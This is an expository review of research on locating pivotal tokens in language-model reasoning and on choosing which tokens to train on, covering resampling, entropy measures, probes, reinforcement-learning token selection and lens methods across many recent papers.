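In one physics question, the fork was at a digit. The model had just written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but it then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. It wrote 9.8, and the outcome distribution then concentrated on that answer. The two candidate digits alone contribute about 1 bit of entropy at that token, as expected when the model hasn't reliably worked out the result.

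Other forks were at tokens that seem unimportant. In a word problem from GSM8K, both change points were at opening brackets. After "weekly consumption", the leading answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely at the start. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar examples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened an internal direction that favours common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead and reached the right answer. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a punctuation mark can determine whether the next clause includes a fact the calculation needs.

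The frequency of change points varied a lot between tasks. The last column of the table below gives the estimated probability that a sampled text contains no token that shifts the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold. When there are two possible answers, the threshold is a shift of about 42 percentage points of probability from one to the other.

| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point | Probability of avoiding a large shift |
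|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Follow a coin through several flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

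CoinFlip has no change points, yet it has only a 20% chance of avoiding a large shift. Both results may hold because the base path always takes the most likely token, and likely tokens can't move the outcome distribution much. A text can have no abrupt change along its own path even if many unlikely tokens would have led to another answer.

Resampling every token of one text took about a million tokens. With only 30 continuations per token, a share near 50% still has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the curve moves up and down even where the tokens make no difference.

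In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this movement is noise. The paper comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose AI agent Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, and sampled 200 continuations per alternative instead of 30. It resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This took nearly 1.8 billion tokens.

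With hundreds of continuations, the curves became smooth except for a few sharp breaks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank in proportion to the number of samples raised to the power −0.49, close to the −0.5 expected from pure sampling noise. So most of the small movements in the earlier curves were probably noise, but the large forks were not. This weakens the impression from *Forking Paths* that a model's answer keeps shifting throughout the text.

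Because the curves are smooth between forks, a researcher can look for the breaks first and then average the counts from neighbouring positions. *Forking Fast* reports that this makes sampling about fifteen times more efficient in the smooth stretches, and about four times more efficient overall without losing accuracy at forks. But at the largest forks, where an improvement would be most useful, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts. Testing fewer positions also reduces accuracy, because the forks are so narrow. When the gap between tested positions grew from 4 to 16 tokens, the error near forks rose from 0.067 to 0.159. Even a fourfold reduction from a million tokens leaves far more computation than the single forward pass that entropy needs.

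### Resampling sentences

For long chains of thought, researchers usually resample whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten difficult maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, then measured the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

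A continuation from just before a sentence often begins by slightly rewording that sentence, which reveals little about what would happen without the original sentence. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed enough in meaning from the original. They measured this difference by comparing vectors from a model that gives similar sentences similar vectors.

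Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step mattered most by this measure. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. When the model had to stop reasoning after each sentence and answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect instead.

The two results are compatible. A calculation supplies a number needed for the answer, so the model is more accurate when made to answer right after the calculation than right before it. But once the model has chosen to do the calculation, resampling from that point usually gives the same number. Resampling therefore attributes the effect to the choice of calculation rather than to the calculation itself. Entropy is also low at calculations that the model reliably gets right.

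Keeping only the continuations with a different meaning complicates this comparison with entropy. Suppose the model expresses the same thought as the original sentence in 95 of 100 continuations. Only five remain after filtering, and in all five the model did something unusual. The test then resembles forcing an unlikely token, so a very predictable sentence can get a high score. The score is also unreliable because it is based on only five answers.

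Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They also point out that KL divergence can be large because probability moved between two irrelevant answers. They propose measuring a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for the probability of reaching a particular answer after the step minus the probability before it. They usually use the model's original answer, and call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed that answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points.

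With 50 continuations from each step, only about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's maths solutions were consequential. The proportion was even lower in thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning. Harder problems were more likely to have at least one consequential step. In a separate test on moral judgements, 58% of the model's responses contained a consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt suggested an answer. The drop is consistent with the answer often being settled before the reasoning begins.

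In correct solutions written without thinking mode, steps that managed uncertainty or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential, which partly agrees with *Thought Anchors*. In incorrect solutions, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely to be consequential, so the model often seems to have gone wrong only at the very end.

However, a sentence's type is a poor guide to its effect in any single case. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its probability of reaching its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That sentence led it to find a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences begin with "Alternatively" and express doubt, so classifying sentences by type would group them together.

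A step can also be necessary even if resampling from it never changes the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression one part at a time. The answer depends on the intermediate values, but a capable model gets the right result whichever point it is resampled from, so every step has an advantage of zero. Resampling finds the steps where the answer could still change, and a reliable computation has few of them.

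### Why handwritten edits mislead

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue against editing a sentence by hand to see what the model does next. Such a sentence is usually one the model would not have written at that point, so the model's response may reflect the oddness of the text as much as its content. They recommend sampling many continuations and choosing one with the desired property, though this takes much more compute. In decision-making tasks, handwritten edits had small and unstable effects compared with sentences chosen this way. Park and Lei's swapped connectives also came from outside the model, which could be one reason why even near-synonyms did so much damage.

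Replacing a sentence only once can also miss an essential plan, because the model may state the plan again a few sentences later and reach the same answer. *Thought Branches* therefore introduces a measure called resilience. The researchers resample a sentence, look for the same content later in the text, and resample wherever it returns until it is gone. The more rounds this takes, the more resilient the content is. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them completely had large effects.

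Resilience also matters when interpreting entropy. Where a model states its plan and how it words it may be uncertain even when the plan itself is almost inevitable. High entropy at one statement of the plan therefore doesn't mean that the model could easily have chosen a different plan.

*Thought Branches* also found influences with no obvious fork. A hint in the prompt could change the answer without the model ever mentioning it. The hint had many small effects on the reasoning, and these persisted after the researchers removed it. The entropy limit allows for this. If 4,000 discarded positions have 0.01 bits of entropy each, none of them can be a large fork, but together they have 40 bits, more than enough to determine the choice between four answers.

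### How well entropy finds forks

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) compared entropy with how much the answers to MATH-500 problems varied under resampling. They used the increase in entropy from one position to the next, because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. In each solution, they chose five positions from the 10% with the largest increases and five from the 10% with the smallest. They regenerated the rest of the text 16 times from each position and counted the distinct answers.

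| | Largest entropy increases | Smallest entropy increases |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, as a share of continuations | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Difference in wording between continuations | 0.287 | 0.216 |

Sixteen attempts gave about ten different answers from the positions with large entropy increases, and seven or eight from the others. Entropy increases therefore give some information about where answers diverge, but the difference is modest.

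The experiment also measures something broader than a fork, because continuations from a given position vary with every choice the model has yet to make, not just the next one. Isolating the effect of one token would require comparing the answers that follow different tokens at the same position. Where the positions fall in the text might also explain part of the difference, since an early position leaves more choices open. The positions with the smallest increases can also include some with high entropy, because the measure is zero wherever entropy has just fallen.

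Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu also provide practical evidence, from a sampler that improves a solution by repeatedly cutting it at some position, rewriting the rest, and deciding whether to keep the new version. In all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, the sampler was more accurate when it cut where entropy rose than when it cut at random positions, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Their theoretical argument for the method is weaker evidence, because it assumes that entropy rises at every decision point and nowhere else.

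For an interpretability researcher, the proportion of false alarms matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues found that most of the planning tokens they identified were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. But they identified planning tokens from recurring phrases, so these figures don't measure how often a different choice at a high-entropy token would change the answer.

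*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) combines entropy with resampling to filter out the false alarms. It first selects the positions with the highest entropy. At each one, it tries several alternative tokens, has the model complete the text, and keeps the position only if enough of the answers change. A position where the model is choosing between "company" and "company's" passes the first stage but should fail the second, since both words lead to the same conclusion.

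The paper applied this to models that judge whether two figures in a company's financial documents mean the same thing. Plausible forks included choices between 2023 and 2024 and between "different" and "consistent". A model trained on human explanations before reinforcement learning mostly had forks at words like these. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone had more forks at "but", "if" and "because". So whether forks are at connectives or content words depends partly on training. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* draws the same distinction within the next-token distribution.

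This two-stage search is probably the most reasonable use of entropy for finding forks. Under ordinary sampling, the entropy limit guarantees that the first stage won't discard a large fork if the threshold is low enough. The paper instead selects a fixed number of positions, which can miss a large fork when a text has more high-entropy positions than that. The method also can't find tokens that matter only when someone forces an unlikely alternative.

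Entropy is a much worse predictor of a token's importance when the test is to remove the token. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) studied small models that learn from a larger model's predictions, and identified tokens whose removal harmed the small model's reasoning. On MATH-500, the size of the effect had almost no correlation with either model's entropy (|r| < 0.07) or with the remaining KL divergence between the two models. The tokens with large effects were spread over the whole range of entropy. This doesn't contradict the resampling results, because any token can be removed, whatever probability the model gave it.

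### Predicting importance from internal vectors

The model's internal vectors might be a better guide than entropy. Like entropy, they are available from a single forward pass, but interpreting them requires a trained probe. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) resampled Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to ten maths questions, then trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from that token's vector.

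To find out whether the vectors contain more than the text does, they trained the same kind of probe on vectors from another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, reading the same text. The error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's own vectors and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Llama's vectors therefore seem to hold some information about its future answers that another model can't recover from the text, although Gemma's vectors gave most of the same improvement over predicting the most common answer.

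This result calls for caution, partly because it comes from only ten questions. The researchers tested the probes on held-out token positions, but neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by detecting which part of the text a vector comes from. Predicting the outcome distribution is also easier than finding the few tokens where it changes. And a comparison with Gemma doesn't show whether the probes would find forks better than entropy does.

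Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards particular answers by adding a vector to its residual stream. In their main example, this worked fairly well until the token where the outcome distribution changed, and hardly at all afterwards. Across that example's token positions, the intervention's success correlated at 0.57 with the probability the model already gave to the desired answer. This suggests that the model's internal state can also become harder to redirect at a fork.

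Reading the text alone doesn't seem to be enough to identify consequential steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues asked language models to judge how much each step changed the probability of the final answer. They scored these judgments by average precision, which was about 0.02 for random guessing and at most about 0.6 given the noise in the resampled labels. Even the best untrained judge scored at most a sixth of that maximum. Training on resampled data raised the score to about 0.3 for incorrect solutions, but only to 0.065–0.10 for correct ones. Incorrect solutions may be easier for a trained judge because their consequential step is often just the one that states the answer.

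Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, report a much larger advantage for internal vectors. Their probes classified steps as important or removable with at least 80% accuracy across five reasoning models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, reached at most 60%. Guessing would give 50%. The probes used only the step's own vectors, computed before the model had written anything that depended on the step. When the model processed the step without the preceding text, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the information depends partly on the preceding text.

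In this experiment, however, a step counts as important if the model needs it to reach the correct answer, so a predictable calculation can qualify even when resampling it would change nothing. The researchers also labeled steps with a method that uses the model's own gradients, and they left out many intermediate cases. Both choices may make the task easier for a probe than for a judge that reads the text.

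*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 paper, addresses the question about forks more directly. It trained small probes on a model's internal vectors to predict how important each sentence is, as measured by resampling, and the probes predicted this reliably. The paper takes this as evidence that resampled importance reflects a real property of the model's computation. But planning sentences are more important on average, so a probe could score well just by recognising them. A stronger test would be whether a probe can pick out the important sentence from several of the same type, like the two expressions of doubt in the geometry problem.

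Some probes are used to find the point where the answer becomes fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the final answer at the end of each reasoning step. The model often moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer within a single step. Probes could recognise these stages from the vectors, even on types of task absent from their training data. Stopping the reasoning once the answer became stable shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. A researcher could use such a probe to choose which part of the text to resample, since few forks should remain once the answer has stopped changing.

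## Tokens that training changes most

Much of entropy's reputation as a guide to important tokens comes from experiments on training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition maths. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. A common method, GRPO, then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish the tokens that made an answer right from the thousands that didn't.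 Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that does this and takes little compute.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, tested entropy for this purpose. Qwen3-8B first answered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US maths competition for strong high-school students. Of the more than a million tokens, about half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss (0.693 nats).

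The researchers then changed the sampling temperature separately at positions with entropy above and below the 0.672 threshold. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at low-entropy positions, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

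The paper interprets this as evidence that high-entropy tokens are forks, but part of the result follows from how temperature works. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, halving the temperature lowers the second to 0.01%, which changes almost nothing. Doubling the temperature raises it to 9%, which would add hundreds of unlikely tokens over thousands of such positions. The resulting nonsense suggests that low-entropy tokens have to be right, not that they are unimportant.

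In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 base models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch, leaving the other 80% out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises). They compared the results with training on all tokens.

| Model | Average on six maths benchmarks, all tokens | Average, top 20% only | Change on AIME 2024 | Change on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
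| Qwen3-32B | 66.59% | 70.69% | +7.71 points | +11.04 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40% | 64.39% | +5.21 points | +4.79 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71% | 54.23% | +1.25 points | +0.83 points |

Training on a fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them in the smallest model, and better in the larger ones. The AIME figures are less precise than they look because each year's competition has only 30 problems. A gain of 11 points is just over three more problems solved per attempt. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers also grew from an average of 5,849 tokens to 7,227, which may explain some of the improvement.

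When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance fell substantially. Training on the 10% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy, instead of the top 20%, made little difference to this model, but 10% was slightly worse for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that the high-entropy tokens help the model keep exploring, because average entropy stayed higher during training with 20% than with 10%, 50% or 100%.

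Training also left the model uncertain in much the same places. In text from the trained Qwen3-14B, about 86% of the positions in its top 20% by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%. Entropy changed most where it was already high. But a stable entropy ranking doesn't show which choices training changed. If a model goes from giving "so" 80% probability and "wait" 20% to the reverse, it will write very different text, but the entropy at that position doesn't change.

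*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* concludes that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all of the improvement. This does not establish that the reasoning happens at these tokens, and the mathematics of training offers a simpler explanation for the result.

### Why near-certain tokens add little to training

Training adjusts a model's weights along the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would make a token more likely. The calculation starts at the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the model samples token x from the distribution p, the gradient of log p(x) is 1 − p(x) for the logit of x and −p(v) for the logit of every other token v. The squared length of this gradient is

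1 − 2p(x) + Σ p(v)², summed over all tokens v.

Averaging over the tokens the model might sample turns the middle term into −2 Σ p(v)², which leaves

1 − Σ p(v)².

This expression equals 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens and about 0.02, or 25 times less, for a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same expression for the average of 1 − p(x), the part of the gradient that applies to the sampled token's own logit.

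This formula doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities. The digits after "17 × 24 =" contribute a large gradient in a model that can't multiply and almost none in a model that can, however much computation it used to produce them. The gradient is large wherever the output can still vary, whether the model is attempting something difficult or choosing between two synonyms.

Near-certain tokens also carry little information about the reward. If 99% of the answers that reach a point continue with the same token, that token appears in both correct and wrong answers, so the pushes to make it more and less likely mostly cancel out. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* makes this precise by applying the entropy limit on forks to the reward instead of the final answer. This lack of information may explain the poor result of the lowest 80% better than small gradients do, because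 common optimisers such as Adam scale up consistently small gradients.

If the loss includes only 20% of a model's predictions, the model can still learn new computation at the other 80% of positions. When training adjusts the prediction of an uncertain token, the gradient flows back through attention to the earlier positions that the prediction used. For example, if a model finishes a calculation and then splits its probability between "correct" and "wrong", training on that one word also changes how the layers process the digits before it.

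### Rules that refine or replace entropy

If entropy only limits how much a model can learn from a token, a better rule might find the useful tokens among the high-entropy ones. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of high-entropy tokens belong to planning phrases, and they select those phrases directly. Their method, HICRA, increases the advantage of every planning token by 20% of its absolute value. This reinforces planning phrases more in correct answers and penalizes them less in wrong ones. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 68.5% under GRPO to 73.1% on AIME 2024, and from 60.0% to 65.1% on AIME 2025. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on four of six benchmarks and got worse on two.

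Encouraging high entropy at every token was much less effective. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 77.6% under GRPO and 80.2% under HICRA. Wang and colleagues also found that which tokens are useful can change during training. In several models, confidence in the calculation steps rose mostly at the start, and later gains coincided with planning phrases becoming more varied. A rule that works late in training may therefore not work early on.

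*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* combines entropy with the sign of the advantage and calls the result signed capacity. The researchers divided tokens into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the token's entropy was above average, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time. Training on low-entropy tokens gave quick early gains that soon levelled off. For correct answers, it took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. For wrong answers, training converged about 1.5 times faster on high-entropy tokens than on low-entropy ones. The model therefore learned something from low-entropy tokens, though less than from high-entropy ones.

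Their method, HAPO, keeps every token but gives more weight to those with above-average entropy and less to the rest. With the paper's settings, it changes a token's advantage by at most 10%. It averaged 48.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO and 47.9% for training on high-entropy tokens alone. Removing the adjustment lowered the average by 1.2 to 1.4 points for the high-entropy groups and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for the low-entropy groups. These differences are in the expected direction but small for benchmarks of this kind.

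Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine entropy with surprisal. Their Relative Surprisal Index is

RSI = 1 − surprisal / entropy.

RSI is zero for a token that is as surprising as the average for its distribution, close to 1 for a very predictable token, and negative for a token that is more surprising than average. When two tokens are equally likely, both have an RSI of zero. If their probabilities are instead 99% and 1%, the likely token has an RSI of 0.82 and the unlikely one about −81.

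Lv and colleagues train only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit. The lower limit removes very unlikely tokens, which can make training unstable, and the upper limit removes predictable ones. They set the upper limit at 0.95 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.9 for the 3B version and 0.8 for the 7B version. In the 99-to-1 example, all three settings discard the unlikely token, but only the 0.8 limit discards the likely one. So the rule can keep near-certain tokens that an entropy threshold would drop.

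Average accuracy on AIME and AMC, another maths competition, was 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points higher than under GRPO in the three models. The gains depended heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the largest model gained only 0.08 points. Lv and colleagues also report that RSI covers more of the tokens whose distributions training had changed than entropy does. But RSI doesn't select a fixed number of tokens, so it may cover more of them simply because it keeps more tokens overall.

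*Beyond Entropy* selects tokens by distributional deviation instead of entropy. At each token position, it averages the next-token distributions across the group of answers to the same problem. It then trains on the 10% of tokens whose distributions have the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from this average. A confident prediction can score highly if the predictions in the other answers differ at that position, and about half of the selected tokens had low entropy. However, the score is hard to interpret because an extra word at the start of one answer would shift its later tokens out of line with those of an otherwise identical answer, making their distributions diverge.

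With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.99% on seven benchmarks, compared with 39.40% under GRPO. But a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B casts doubt on whether the selected tokens were responsible for such gains. The model solved 66.23% of GSM8K problems after training on the selected 10% of tokens and 60.62% after training on the other 90%. With four attempts per problem, the figures were 85.31% and 85.08%, so training on the discarded tokens worked almost as well. The paper gives two different GRPO scores for this model and benchmark, 57.45% and 61.51%, which suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much.

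*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) measured how the probability of each token in 400 solutions changed when the prompt praised the solution as correct and brilliant, and when it condemned the solution as wrong and terrible. Of the tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both prompts, 91 to 96% changed in the same direction. Praise and blame should have had opposite effects if these changes showed which tokens deserved credit. The large changes were mostly at words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and operators hardly changed.

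They concluded that these changes measure sensitivity to the prompt rather than a token's contribution to the answer. Their method, counterfactual credit reallocation, therefore reduces the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% and redistributes the difference within the answer. Compared with GRPO, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.6% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 65.0% to 68.3% in Qwen3-4B. Giving the same tokens up to 20% more weight also beat GRPO, though by less. Training collapsed when the maximum reduction was 50% or more, so even these easily replaced words have to keep some of their weight.

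These rules give more weight to different tokens. HICRA increases the weight of planning phrases, counterfactual credit reduces the weight of many of the connectives that often introduce them, and distributional deviation selects about as many low-entropy tokens as high-entropy ones. Yet each beats GRPO on average in its own tests. Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that a rule selects the tokens that matter. A rule can also raise accuracy by keeping answers varied or making training more stable.

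Training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy has had mixed results when other researchers used it as a baseline. The scores below are averages over each paper's own maths or mixed benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Model | GRPO on all tokens | High-entropy tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05% | 29.88% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53% | 17.86% |
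| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15% | 11.64% |
| *Beyond Entropy* | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.40% | 37.53% |
| *Beyond Entropy* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.22% | 18.66% |
| *Beyond Entropy* | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.52% | 8.26% |
| *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 53.9% | 53.7% |

The high-entropy rule performed better in three of the eight comparisons. All of these models are smaller than those in which *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found its largest gains, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the training method, which would be surprising if high-entropy tokens were simply where reasoning happens.

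### Confident errors

Entropy can't reveal a mistake that a model makes confidently. *TIP* (2026) examines such mistakes in distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher's predictions. Suppose the student gives the digit 8 a probability of 99% and 6 a probability of 1%, while the teacher gives the reverse. The student's entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 6.5 bits. *TIP* scores each token by multiplying this divergence by a factor that is larger when the student's entropy is low, then trains on the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. It reports that these tokens provide many corrections, although a filter that keeps only high-entropy tokens would discard them.

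Reinforcement learning has more trouble with the same error because no teacher suggests the right digit. The student writes 6 in only one attempt in a hundred, so a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of including a 6. If every answer contains the wrong digit and fails, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. The most damaging mistake in a solution could therefore be at a token with low entropy, low surprisal and almost no effect on training.

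The blog post *Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025) looked for tokens where a student model was confident but a teacher model disagreed. It examined more than 300,000 tokens from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers to hard maths problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Wrong answers contained more of these tokens. However, many of the highest-scoring tokens were formatting marks or openings such as "To" and "First", so a strong disagreement may mean only that the teacher would have laid out the solution differently. Harder problems could also explain the link, by producing both more disagreement and more wrong answers.

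### Comparing a model before and after training

The distribution shift between two versions of a model shows directly where training changed the predictions. In the earlier example, "so" and "wait" exchange probabilities of 80% and 20%. The entropy stays at 0.72 bits, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two versions is 0.28 bits.

In 2023 and 2024, comparisons of base models with their chat versions found the largest shifts mostly at stylistic tokens. For harmful requests, safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of the response, where the model begins to refuse or comply. So a large shift could reflect a change in tone or in what the model is willing to do, and its size alone doesn't show which.

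*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the shift caused by reinforcement learning on maths. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, one from a conservative recipe called SimpleRL and one from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes. The base model and each trained version predicted every token of answers that the trained version had written. The divergence between their predictions was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Training on example answers instead of rewards shifted the predictions at many more positions.

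The shifts were largest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again near the end. Positions with large shifts often had function words, reasoning terms or pieces of equations, while numbers and operators were common where the shift was small. But a token's type was a poor predictor of how large the shift would be. "The" was among the most common tokens at strongly shifted positions, even though there was hardly any shift at the vast majority of its occurrences.

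For SimpleRL, the large shifts were mostly at positions where the base model's entropy was high. DAPO also changed many low-entropy predictions, so an entropy filter would have missed part of its effect. Neither recipe introduced many new candidate tokens. At strongly shifted positions, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

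To test whether the shifted tokens caused the improvement, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the two models. In one test, the base model generated the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the base model continued alone. In the other, the trained model generated the answer and the base model supplied the tokens at the shifted positions. The table shows roughly how many swaps erased the difference in accuracy on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

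| Training recipe | Who chose the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, swapping in only 13 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to more than 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, and accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the improvement didn't depend on a single token.

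The gains from inserting the trained model's tokens are stronger evidence than the losses from inserting the base model's tokens. The losses could partly reflect a general sensitivity to disturbance, since many of the base model's tokens looked just as reasonable to a human reader as the ones they replaced. Park and Lei saw similar damage when they swapped connectives for near-synonyms. Random disturbance would rarely triple a model's accuracy, so the trained model's choices at these positions must have been useful.

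It is less surprising that the useful choices were at the positions with the largest shifts. Where two distributions are almost the same, sampling from one instead of the other changes almost nothing, so the difference in behaviour has to come from the positions where they diverge. The experiment's more informative results are that these positions are few and that the base model can complete the rest of the solution. *Sparse but Critical* therefore describes this training as steering the model towards solutions it could already write.

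*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a similar test to compare measures. It selected tokens for replacement by entropy, by the divergence between the models, or by the signed change in the token's log-probability, log p(trained) − log p(base). All three could raise accuracy to the trained model's level, but the signed change needed the fewest replacements. In the example with "so" and "wait", the divergence is 0.28 bits whichever word the base model writes, while the signed change is −2 bits for "so", which training made less likely, and +2 bits for "wait". The signed change can therefore distinguish a "so" that may need replacing from a "wait" that doesn't, which probably explains why it needs fewer replacements. Entropy also selects many positions where no replacement is needed.

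The shift was a much less useful guide to which tokens to train on. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Meng and colleagues found that giving extra weight during training to tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot raised average accuracy from 42.48% to 45.05%, while giving it to tokens whose probabilities had changed little raised accuracy to 44.92%. The difference between the two results is well within the variation between runs.

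Comparing two versions of a model also can't show the computation they share. If the base model already multiplies correctly, the trained model will predict the same digits and the shift there will be close to zero, even though the answer still depends on them. Training could also change what the layers compute at a digit or a comma without changing the next-token distribution at that position, if the result affects only a later prediction. The shift would then appear at the later token.

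## Tokens whose prediction settles late in the layers

Comparing the layers of one model might still reveal computation that it shares with another version of the model. When a model computes 17 × 24, its final prediction is confident, but the prediction at its middle layers may not be the right digit yet. The layer where the right digit becomes the most likely could indicate how much computation the prediction took.

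### How the lenses work

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the final vector equals any middle vector h plus the updates from later layers. The model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token a logit. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero and applies the same rescaling and matrix to h.

This works well only if the missing updates roughly cancel out and the middle layers store information in the same directions as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) relaxes both assumptions. The tuned lens replaces h with Ah + b before the final step, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. The vector makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix corrects for directions that change between layers. Training adjusts only A and b, to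 minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. Training took under an hour on eight GPUs.

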